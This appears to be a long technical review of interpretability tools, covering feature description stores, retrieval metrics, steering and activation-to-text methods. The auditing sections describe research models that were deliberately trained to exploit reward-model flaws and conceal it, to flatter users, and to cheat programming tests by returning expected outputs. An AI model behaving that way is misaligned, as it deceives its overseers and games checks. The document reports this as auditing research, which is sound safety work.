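| Question | Right answer | Answer if read as a date or verse | Answer if read as a version number |
|---|---|---|---|
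| 9.8 or 9.11? | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.11 |
| 9.8 or 9.79? | 9.8 | No such date or verse | 9.79 |
| 9.1 or 9.11? | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 |

If the unmodified model also gets the second question wrong, dates and verses can't be the whole explanation. The third question tests whether switching off the neurons merely makes the model prefer the number with fewer digits. If so, switching them off will correct the first answer but make the third wrong. A full test would use many pairs of each type and compare the results with those from switching off the same number of other active neurons.

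### A hidden objective and four teams

In the 9.11 example, the user already knew what had gone wrong. An auditor checking a model for unwanted tendencies starts with much less information. Researchers can measure how well auditors do by planting a tendency in a model and asking people who don't know about it to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Language models often learn from a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to keep quiet about this. It also exploited the other five, so it had learned the general objective of pleasing reward models and not just the 47 behaviours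 it was trained to show.

Four teams investigated the model. Three of them received the training data, in which one in 10,000 texts was a planted document. Finding these documents was the decisive step.

| Team | Access | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, data and SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model, data and SAEs | 11 | 31 | Yes |
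| 3 | Model and data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 14 | More than 70 | No |

The researcher who solved the game for team 1 ran the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" through the model and examined the features active on the final full stop. The researcher went through almost 200 before finding one whose most strongly activating texts included the planted documents. Examining the features active on the word "behaviors" would have revealed it much sooner. In the follow-up analysis, adding up each feature's activation over the whole prompt generally worked best.

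Team 2 first collected odd behaviours by talking to the model. They found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, then looked at features with similar directions. When they later put the collected behaviours into one prompt, a feature for reward-model flaws ranked eighth by activation. Team 3 had the model continue answers that began as if it were planning what not to mention, and some continuations referred to reward models. The team found the planted documents by searching the data for keywords, helped by a recurring fictional name.

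Team 1's speed is weaker evidence that features reveal what a model hides than it first seemed. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search of the training data, and a planted document ranked 20th. The search used a small separate embedding model and not the audited model, so it can't have revealed anything hidden inside the audited model. The feature, too, may have been responding only to text about the behaviour of AI systems.

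Features did better than semantic search when the prompt did not state the topic. When the prompt was a conversation in which the model added chocolate to a recipe, semantic search usually failed to find the planted documents, but active features could still lead to them. Features also worked when the prompt gave no clue about the topic. The researchers examined the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary conversations. Of a million features, 83 were active on more than 90% of these markers, and two of those concerned reward-model flaws.

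The last method suits questions about general tendencies, because the auditor doesn't need to guess the topic and has only 83 features to read. However, the people who tried it already knew the answer, and they thought to look at that marker only after noticing a relevant feature there.

In all these cases, the auditors started with features active on a text rather than with a search of written descriptions. They also relied on the training texts linked to each feature, so a record that keeps those texts is more useful for an audit than one with only a label. The game may have been easier than a real audit because the training data contained explicit statements of the secret. Four teams of different sizes are also too few for a firm comparison of methods.

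### An agent plays the same game

Anthropic later gave the task to an investigator agent, a language model that can talk to the audited model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Within a single run, it often stuck to its first idea. When an outer loop ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

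Extra attempts alone could account for a gain of this size. If each run independently succeeds 13% of the time, at least one of four runs will succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so the higher figure doesn't show that combining findings improves the investigation itself.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and "semantic search" were key to winning the game. The semantic search covers the audited model's training data, not descriptions of its units, so the result is not evidence that a store of such descriptions helps. The researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game. They took steps against overfitting, but its success rate could be lower elsewhere.

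Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public model that also exploits flaws in reward models and hides that it does so. Readers can use it to try their own tools on this task.

### Good evidence that doesn't help

Testing tools on a single planted objective can't show which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one behaviour is to always praise the work of Anthropic researchers but treat other users normally.

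They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess, again in two ways, which gave four models per behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations. At the end of a run, the agent could name up to ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if at least one was right.

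| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
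| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE tool is the closest of these to a description store. It runs 50 general prompts through the audited model, takes the 50 most active features at each token, and drops tokens whose features have no common theme. The agent then reads what remains. Overall, the tool provided little benefit on any type of model.

The SAE tool did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation that shows up when the conversation turns to specific laws. In one set of runs, the agent without extra tools found the bias once in 16 attempts. With the SAE tool it succeeded eight times, because features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. Continuing plain text with the helper model worked better, with 15 successes.

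Sheshadri and colleagues call the underlying problem a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that tools that provide accurate evidence often fail to help the agent find the behaviour. They give three reasons for it.

Agents don't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. The helper model made such a difference largely because it produced many varied prompts without the agent having to think of them.

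Tools can also distract agents. Agents with Petri's reports found deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the reports, but they found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read the reports questioned the audited model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the reports.

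Finally, an agent may draw the wrong conclusion from useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test results. The SAE tool found a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating.

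The builder of a description store can act on these points by having the system run standard searches automatically, return a few groups of features instead of a long list, and suggest a specific test for each group. For the programming feature, it could suggest giving the model a problem that has no solution. AuditBench shows why such a system needs to be tested with the person or agent who will use it, since they may still answer wrongly when the results include a relevant feature.

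The success rate also depended heavily on the training method. Across all tools, it averaged 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help with their tools. Better agents may also learn more from feature descriptions, but they would learn more from plain conversation too.

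### Turning activations into text directly

Some newer methods skip the store and have a language model turn an activation into words. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) credits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues with the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses two language models. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a verbaliser reads an activation h and writes a short text z. A reconstructor, R, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

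1 − cos(R(z), h),

which is 0 when the rebuilt activation points in exactly the same direction as the original.

An SAE also rebuilds activations, but from a list of features that someone has to label afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this labelling as the slowest and least reliable stage. An NLA uses ordinary English instead of features, so it doesn't need labelling.

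An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the studied model that answers questions about an activation, such as what the model is about to do. The logit lens is a simpler method that applies the model's final step to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

All three methods describe the model's state at one point in one text, so they suit questions about a particular output, where a stored description of a unit's usual behaviour may not apply. But they can't list all the units related to dogs, and their text doesn't identify a unit to ablate. They also have to run again for every activation, while a stored description can be reused.

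AuditBench tested oracles and SAE features with the same agent. Oracles were one of the two strongest tools for examining the model's internals. In the AI regulation runs described above, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with oracles, compared with eight with SAE features. Overall, oracles did worse than the methods that used a helper model to write prompts.

An NLA's text can also contain false details. Training rewards text that helps rebuild the activation, but does not check each claim. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour during training, but also included more details that the context did not support. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced false claims and improved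 results on auditing tasks, partly by using activations from several layers and positions. It also found that training for too long could make some auditing results worse.

A plausible description may add little to what a reader could get from the text itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* by having agents predict whether changing a detail of a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the conversation. Anyone building a system to explain outputs should include the same comparison, because reading activations is only worthwhile if it adds to what the conversation shows.

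A user can still combine direct decoding with a store. If an NLA's text for the 9.11 question mentioned Bible verses, the user could search the store for neurons whose descriptions also mention them, switch those neurons off and see whether the answer changes.

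## Measuring whether retrieval finds the right units

The quality of an answer depends on both the search and whoever reads its results. To test the search alone, researchers write queries, list the correct units for each, and count how many of those units the search returns.

### Precision, recall and chance

Suppose 20 of the dog classifier's 224 filters respond to dogs, and a search for them returns ten filters. The first is wrong, the second is right, and six of the ten are right overall.

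| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@k | Correct units in the top k, divided by k | 6/10 = 60% |
| Recall@k | Correct units in the top k, divided by all correct units | 6/20 = 30% |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank of the first correct unit | 1/2 |
| Recall expected by chance | k/N, where N is the number of units in the store | 10/224 = 4.5% |
| Precision expected by chance | All correct units, divided by N | 20/224 = 8.9% |

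Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages the reciprocal rank of the first correct unit over all queries. It suits a user who needs one good unit, whereas recall matters more to someone who wants to ablate every filter that detects dogs.

The number of correct units also limits how high precision and recall can go. Ten results can't include all 20 dog filters, so recall@10 can't exceed 50%. A question about filter 81 has only one correct unit, so its precision@10 can't exceed 10%, even if filter 81 comes first. An average over both kinds of question is hard to interpret without knowing how many of each it includes.

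### Gold sets built from the records

Chouman and colleagues used software to build their gold sets from the stored records. If a question names a unit, the gold set is that unit. If it names a concept, the gold set is every unit whose record lists the concept among its top three classes (for a filter) or top five attributes (for a face dimension). For a question about a unit's relations, the gold set is the unit's stored neighbours whose correlations have the right sign.

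A gold set of this kind tests whether the search can find what the store contains, but not whether the contents are true. A search for dogs that returns filter 81 gets credit if the filter's description mentions dogs, even if the filter responds to brown fur. If someone shuffled the descriptions among the filters and rebuilt the gold sets, the scores for concept queries would stay about the same, although nearly every description would be false.

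Chouman and colleagues reply that the weaker methods in their comparison had access to the same statistics and still scored far lower. This is a fair argument that not every method would do well on these gold sets, but it isn't evidence that the gold sets are correct. The circularity matters for questions about concepts but is harmless for questions that name a unit, because the right record for dimension 63 is the one with that number.

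### Precision on the two image networks

The test had 50 queries for each network: 20 that name a unit, 15 about concepts, 10 about relations and 5 about changing the output. The table shows precision@5.

| Version | Face network | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.6% | 96.8% |
| Exact match only | 62.4% | 71.2% |
| Keyword search combined with semantic search | 18.0% | 20.4% |
| Full system without exact match | 4.8% | 26.0% |
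| Semantic search, with codes such as DIM_063 added | 3.2% | 17.2% |
| The same statistics written as prose | 3.7% | 2.8% |

Most of the gap between 89.6% and 18.0% seems to come from an exact-match lookup of the identifier, though Chouman and colleagues present it as evidence that structured records make retrieval work. The keyword method merges two similarity scores and apparently has no such lookup. Without the lookup, the structured system does worse than the keyword method on the face network and only slightly better on the classifier. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same lookup.

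The other parts of the system made little difference to precision. On the face network, a basic version without the conversational layer scored 94.0%, higher than the full system. Six further versions, each with one part removed or switched off, also scored 94.0%. One searched only the index of dimensions, so the extra indices did not improve precision on these queries. They may still help with general questions, which the test did not include.

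The scores for two kinds of query support combining exact match with semantic search.

| Query and method | Face network | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Names a unit, exact match | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Names a unit, semantic search | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Names a concept, exact match | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Names a concept, semantic search | 78.0% | 86.7% |

Chance accuracy is fairly high for the concept queries. Each of the classifier's 224 filter records lists three of the ten classes, so an average class appears in about 67 records and a random choice would be correct 30% of the time. For the face network, a random choice would be correct 12.5% of the time. Semantic search scores well above chance on both networks, while exact match scores close to chance on the classifier.

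### Checking the arithmetic

The overall scores don't fit the description of the test. Multiplying precision by k gives the average number of correct results.

| Results returned | Classifier: precision | Classifier: correct results | Face network: precision | Face network: correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.8% | 4.84 | 89.6% | 4.48 |
| 10 | 48.4% | 4.84 | 56.2% | 5.62 |
| 20 | 24.2% | 4.84 | 46.8% | 9.36 |

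If precision counted units, the 20 queries that name a single unit could score at most 20% each at k = 5. Even with perfect scores on the other 30 queries, the average could not exceed 68%. The reported scores are higher, so precision probably counts documents, and each unit has several.

The classifier's results fit this reading closely. Its store has 943 documents, with five for 47 of the filters and four for each of the others. If 42 queries had five correct documents and the other eight had four, 242 of the 250 top-five results would be correct, or 96.8%. Retrieving 10 or 20 results per query would add no correct documents, because the top five would already include them all.

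But this pattern implies that every query was about a single filter. With 15 queries about classes, each matching about 67 filters, the number of correct results should keep rising as the search returns more.

Recall has a similar problem. Chouman and colleagues report 100% at all three values of k, and explain that the gold sets contain only one to five units. But under their definition, the gold set for an average class has about 67 filters, so five results could reach a recall of at most about 7%. For the face network, the number of correct results rises from 4.48 to 9.36 after recall has reached 100%. This is possible if recall counts units and precision counts documents, because the extra results can be further documents about units already found.

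The scores by query type are also inconsistent with the overall scores. On the face network, semantic search scored 78% on concept queries. If these were 15 of 50 equally weighted queries, they would contribute 23.4 percentage points to the average (0.3 × 78), and the 20 queries that name a unit would add another 2. The overall score would then be at least 25.4%, but the reported score is 4.8%. On the classifier, the minimum would be 30.0%, compared with a reported 26.0%.

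The two breakdowns may therefore come from different query sets or use different weights. Until someone reruns the test, the 96.8% is best read as evidence that looking up a filter by its number works. The evidence is weaker for concept search, which is the harder part of the task.

### Seven known heads in GPT-2

For GPT-2, Chouman and colleagues used a better gold set of seven attention heads that earlier research had linked to completing the sentence about Mary and John. Because the list comes from outside the store, a false record can lower the score. The list is not fully independent, however, because the concepts in the records come from the same line of research.

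It's also unclear which heads are in the gold set. The paper calls them seven name-mover heads in layers 7 to 9, but its list of known heads has only two name movers in those layers. The seven may be the three main name movers, one of which is in layer 10, and four heads that reduce attention to the repeated name. A published gold set should list its members so that others can check them.

The researchers worded the query in eight ways and averaged the results. The last row is the exact chance level, k/144.

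| Recall | k = 7 | k = 15 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics and relations fields | 0.089 | 0.232 | 0.411 |
| Whole record as one embedding | 0.071 | 0.179 | 0.339 |
| Keyword search | 0.000 | 0.071 | 0.143 |
| Random heads, as reported | 0.018 | 0.143 | 0.304 |
| Random heads, calculated | 0.049 | 0.104 | 0.208 |

A recall of 0.411 means that the top 30 contained 2.9 of the seven heads on average, compared with 1.5 by chance. Chouman and colleagues also say that the search found five of the seven, which would be a recall of 0.714. Five may be the count for the best wording, or the number of heads found with at least one wording.

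The reported value for random heads, 0.304, is almost 50% higher than it should be. Eight wordings and seven heads give 56 chances to find a head, and 17 out of 56 is 0.304, so the value may come from only eight random draws. Eight draws would find about 12 heads on average, and they would find 17 or more roughly one time in 20. k/N gives this baseline exactly, so there is no need to estimate it with random draws.

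The apparent improvement depends on the baseline. A recall of 0.411 is 1.35 times the reported random value and 1.97 times the calculated one. The paper's text gives 1.75 times, which matches the ratio from a separate causal test.

A random ranking of the 144 heads puts at least three of the seven in the top 30 about 16% of the time, so a single result of about 2.9 out of seven would be weak evidence. Eight wordings of a question add less evidence than eight separate questions would, because they tend to return similar heads. Five out of seven would be stronger evidence, since a random ranking does that well about 0.5% of the time, and the best of eight independent random rankings does so about 3.5% of the time.

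### Which fields help

The same seven heads served to test which fields to include in the search. These are the values of recall@30.

| Text used for the search | Recall@30 |
|---|---|
| Semantics and relations | 0.411 |
| Semantics, relations and guidance | 0.375 |
| All six fields, searched separately | 0.196 |
| The same text, split at random into two groups | 0.20–0.22 |
| Chance | 0.208 |

Chouman and colleagues started with three fields: semantics, relations and guidance. Removing semantics or relations made the results significantly worse, but removing guidance did not. They conclude that semantics and relations are the smallest set that works best. They add that these two fields rank the heads differently, with a correlation of −0.20, so each can find heads that the other misses.

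The random split was meant to separate the effect of structure from that of content. The researchers divided each head's text into two arbitrary groups, using ten random seeds in each of three set-ups. Recall was 0.20–0.22, much lower than with the two chosen fields. That is the chance level, so the comparison shows only that the chosen fields beat chance. The full six-field record is also at chance, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to index every field.

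Putting the whole record into one embedding gave 0.339, or 19 of 56 heads, compared with 23 for the two chosen fields. The difference between organised and unorganised text is four heads across eight wordings of one question. If the random groups included text from the identity and dynamics fields, which make this search worse, the control mixes the effect of structure with the effect of leaving that text out. A cleaner control would split only the text of the semantics and relations fields.

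Results for single fields also weaken the case for the pair. The relations field alone found three of the seven heads in its top 30, a recall of 0.429. The semantics field found one, which is below chance, and the identity field found none. These figures seem to come from a single query, since every recall is a multiple of one seventh. If so, one head more or fewer would change the order of the fields.

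The MRR values in the same test can't be MRR as usually defined. For the field with attention-head properties, one of the top seven results was a correct head, so the reciprocal rank of the first correct head must be at least 1/7, or 0.143, but the reported value is 0.057. This may be an average over all seven heads rather than the value for the first one found. Either way, it isn't comparable with MRR from other studies.

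The researchers used the same seven heads to compare field combinations and to report results for the best one. Testing on new heads with a different known role would show whether semantics and relations are a good choice in general.

### Different wordings of the same question

Paraphrased questions, such as "which heads copy a name?" and "which heads repeat a person mentioned earlier?", should retrieve much the same heads. On GPT-2, using the larger embedding model raised the correlation between rankings for paraphrased questions from 0.35 to 0.84 for the identity field, from 0.58 to 0.80 for dynamics, and from 0.86 to 0.93 for relations. Chouman and colleagues treat 0.7 as the minimum for practical use.

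Retrieval can give consistent results across different wordings and still miss the right units. With the larger model, the identity field's rankings were similar across wordings, but none of the seven heads was in the top 30. Tests with paraphrases therefore need to measure recall or precision for each wording, as well as agreement between rankings.

### Choosing a feature by its label or by examples

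These tests use the store's own records or a handful of known heads. Steering researchers have to choose a feature for each of many concepts and then measure what it does, so their work provides larger tests. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing features.

The concepts are 500 Neuronpedia labels from each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the first method picks the feature that has that label. The second ignores labels and picks the feature whose activation best separates 72 texts that contain the concept from 72 that don't.

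Detection is the probability that a new text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The texts without the concept included difficult cases, such as texts that use the same word in another sense. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero.

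| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen by activation on examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference between average activations, no SAE | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

In the first row, the query is the label itself, so the search can't fail. The low detection score therefore shows how much can be lost through the labels alone. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas. For a user who wants to detect a concept, choosing units by examples is clearly better. But the classifier that only counts words does almost as well, so the test texts may be easy to tell apart by vocabulary.

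Choosing by examples did not improve steering, which depends on what a feature does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure this with an output score. They give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplify the feature and look at the 20 tokens that its direction should promote. For the highest-ranked of these tokens, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

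P = (1 − r/V) × p.

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. One feature that activates on the word "primary" scored close to zero, and strongly amplifying that feature made the model repeat "school". Another feature, whose direction promotes the word "hair", scored 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features above a minimum output score.

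| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Wu and colleagues' result, no minimum | 0.191 | 0.140 |

They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is roughly the difference from the last row. Their results without a minimum were already much better than that row, so something else in their set-up also helped. Compared with those results, the filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the same filter raised the scores of three models by 71–80%, for example from 0.133 to 0.233.

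The filter also reduces coverage, because it drops concepts whose feature scores poorly instead of finding better features for them. A minimum score of 0.01 removed about 60% of features in a random sample from all layers. A search system that uses the filter should report how many queries return no result, or show the low-scoring features further down with a warning.

### Labels from human tags

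In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better steering from features that they chose and labelled using human-tagged posts. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 9B and calculated the share of each post's tokens on which each feature was active. They then matched features to tags such as "baseball" based on this activity, and took the 50 best pairs among tags with enough posts and features with a sufficient output score.

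On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that AxBench uses for comparison. They did far better than 100 random features with Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, so choosing features by activation helped steering here.

AxBench set a different task, so its results don't necessarily conflict with these. Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept, including those for which the SAE may have no good feature, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches and ignore the rest. Jørgensen and Hansen's tags were also simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, and prompting also worked better with these tags. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature and used sparser SAEs, although their comparison suggests sparsity mattered little.

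One of their checks separates the choice of features from the quality of the labels. They kept Neuronpedia's original labels and compared the features their procedure selected with random ones. The selected features still steered better. Part of the improvement therefore comes from finding features that steer well, regardless of their labels.

### Choosing by estimated effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why activations on examples can be a poor guide to steering. The examples show how the output varies with the activations that ordinary prompts produce, but steering can push the activations in a direction that none of those prompts produced. Two networks could give identical outputs on every example and different outputs when steered in that direction, so no statistic calculated from the examples alone can determine the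 effect of steering.

Gradients, which the attribution search described earlier also uses, provide the missing information because they cover every direction. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 when completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient had predicted both results fairly well. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards, so it only illustrates the point.

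The main evidence comes from four pairs of models and SAEs. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91–97% of cases. Linear probes, which fit the output to the activations, were right in only 17–35%. This is worse than guessing between up and down, perhaps because a probe can also predict no change. On prompts not used to choose the features, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes.

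The test measured how much the answer changed, not whether the text stayed fluent, so a large effect is not always useful. For a description store, it is better to use the search to list candidates, then rank them with a test that matches the user's purpose. Activation on labelled examples suits detection, while output scores or attribution suit steering.

### A protocol for testing retrieval

The following test would separate a working lookup from a search that finds the right units.

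1. **Collect the queries first.** Ask likely users what they want to know before anyone reads the records. Chouman and colleagues generated their queries with software and list this as a limitation. Queries written from the records tend to use the same words as the records.

2. **Build gold sets from outside the store.** For "which filters respond to dogs?", run new labelled photographs through the classifier and list the filters that respond clearly more to dogs than to other classes, including filters with no label. For steering queries, use the units that pass an intervention test. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), researchers searched stored explanations for concepts that earlier work had found in another vision model. They call their findings anecdotal, but such published findings are a useful starting point for a gold set.

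3. **Allow for more than one right answer.** *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports several features in one layer with nearly identical descriptions related to coffee. If only one of them is in the gold set, the score depends on luck. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend also checking whether a description fits unrelated features, which would produce false matches.

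4. **Pool the results in a large store.** Nobody can test 50 million units for every query. Instead, run several search methods, test the top 20 results from each on the network, and use the units that pass as the gold set. Recall is then relative to this pool and will look better than it is if all the methods miss the same units.

5. **Reword every query.** Write at least five versions, calculate the average for each query, and report the worst version too. Rewordings do not count as extra queries when calculating the margin of error.

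6. **Report each type of query separately.** Give the number of queries, the ceiling and the chance level next to each score. If a search succeeds on 80% of 15 concept queries, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, while with 100 queries it is about eight.

7. **Use baselines that could win.** Give keyword search the same identifier lookup as the full system. Also shuffle the descriptions among the units and repeat the concept queries with the original gold sets. The score should fall to about chance, and if it doesn't, the gold sets or the scoring code need checking.

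8. **Include queries with no right answer.** Ask for a concept that the network doesn't represent, such as a cattle breed for which no neuron responds, and count how often the system still returns a unit as a match.

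## Checking answers against the records and against the network

Even when a search returns the right records, the answer can include claims that the records don't support, or name units that have little effect on the behaviour the user asked about. Comparing the answer with the records reveals the first problem, but finding the second requires changing the network.

### Correct figures and unsupported claims

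Chouman and colleagues use two measures of response faithfulness. Factual accuracy is the share of quoted figures and labels that match the retrieved records. Attribution is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved records support. They calculate attribution with an adapted version of RAGAS, an evaluation method that checks whether the retrieved text implies each statement in an answer.

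The paper defines factual accuracy as a yes-or-no result for a whole answer. But it reports values such as 97.9%, and an average of 50 yes-or-no results would be a multiple of 2%, so the measure probably counts individual figures. The scores are for three language models when the search returned five results.

| Model writing the answers | Face network: accuracy | Face network: attribution | Classifier: accuracy | Classifier: attribution |
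|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | 64.5% | 96.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus | 99.2% | 47.1% | 99.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.3% | 37.8% | 96.5% | 61.6% |

Nearly all the numbers were right, but between a third and almost two thirds of the claims had no support. An invented answer about dimension 63 of the face network shows how both can be true.

| Claim in the answer | Figure matches the record? | Supported by the record? |
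|---|---|---|
| Its correlation with wearing lipstick is 0.303. | Yes | Yes |
| Its variance is 0.0174. | Yes | Yes |
| It responds to the colour of the lips. | No figure | No |
| Changing it leaves the rest of the face as it was. | No figure | No |
| The network learned it because many people in the photographs wear make-up. | No figure | No |

Both figures the answer quotes are correct, so its factual accuracy is 100%. Only two of its five claims have support, so its attribution is 40%. The third claim may be true, but a correlation with lipstick could also come from eye make-up or long hair.

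Low attribution is not always a fault. A sentence explaining what an autoencoder is would count as unsupported if the records don't cover it, but it does no harm. Unsupported claims about the network being studied are dangerous, and a single percentage doesn't separate the two kinds. More than half of Claude Opus's claims for the face network went beyond the evidence. Chouman and colleagues interpret the model's high accuracy and lower attribution as a conservative style, which is hard to accept for that network.

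Longer answers can include more such claims. When the researchers raised the limit on Qwen3-8B's answers from 500 to 4,000 tokens, attribution fell from 61.8% to 57.1%. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 98.5%, so choosing the limit by accuracy alone would have favored the longest answers.

A check of factual accuracy can also miss errors. For example, the evidence for a question about dimension 63 also contains figures for dimensions 67 and 351. If the software accepts any number in the evidence, an answer can attribute another dimension's correlation to dimension 63 and still pass. The check should compare the unit, the field and the value together.

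One of the paper's results also suggests that the accuracy measure depends on more than the records. Switching off the step that rewrites follow-up questions left retrieval precision at 94.0% but cut accuracy from 81.5% to 20.3%. The test questions were apparently all single questions with nothing to rewrite, and the paper doesn't explain the drop.

Neither measure penalises omissions. An answer that reports filter 81's score of 0.92 for dog but leaves out its 0.31 for cat gets full marks on both, although the cat score matters to anyone about to amplify the filter. *From Scenes to Elements* (2026), which tests descriptions of images, adds a measure of omissions, the share of the relevant evidence that an answer cites. Attribution was low there too, with even the best set-up leaving more than half of the sentences unsupported.

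### Testing the software that checks the claims

An attribution score is reliable only if the automatic checker behind it correctly judges whether a cited source supports a sentence. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) compared eight such checkers with human judgments. Each score below is the probability that a checker ranks a supported sentence above an unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance.

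| Checker | Short factual claims | One set of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to judge whether one text implies another | 0.904 | 0.531 |
| BERTScore, which compares the words' embeddings | 0.692 | 0.909 |
| MiniCheck, built for checking claims against sources | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The best checker for short claims scored close to chance on the long answers. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the same checker scored 0.80 on a different set of long answers, higher than any other checker. Picking the checker with the best average score on the other datasets gave a score that was, on average, 0.172 below that of the best checker available. A language model with a suitable prompt avoided such failures, but it cost about 100 times as much and was not always the best.

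None of these datasets resembles a store of unit records, in which two documents may differ by a single number. Builders should therefore label a sample of their own system's claims by hand, perhaps 200, and choose the checker that agrees best with those labels. The sample should include claims that are true of a neighbouring unit but false of the one in question. Ding and colleagues ran a similar test with misleading passages that shared many words with the right one. Matching by word overlap selected a misleading passage 22.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for matching by meaning. Matching by meaning would probably help less with dimensions 63 and 64, whose records can be alike in both wording and meaning.

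The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) recommends testing correctness in every system that generates text from evidence, regardless of what else is measured. For a description store, that includes testing whether the stored descriptions are correct.

### What the human ratings can show

Fifteen people with varying expertise rated five-turn conversations with Chouman and colleagues' two image-network systems. They scored seven qualities, including correctness, faithfulness and usefulness, from 1 to 5, and completed 612 assessments. Two language models also rated conversations on the same scale.

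| Rater | Face network | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 4.17 | 4.40 |
| Intermediates | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| Experts | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| All people | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| Claude Opus | 4.60 | 4.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.25 | 4.27 |

The raters hardly agreed with each other, although the average ratings look good. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, was 0.066 for the face network and 0.060 for the classifier. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.021 and −0.009, respectively.

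Chouman and colleagues attribute this to experts being stricter than beginners. A constant difference in strictness lowers both measures even if everyone agrees on which answers are better. They also report that 78.4% of rating pairs for the face network and 75.9% for the classifier were within one point of each other, which they call strong practical agreement.

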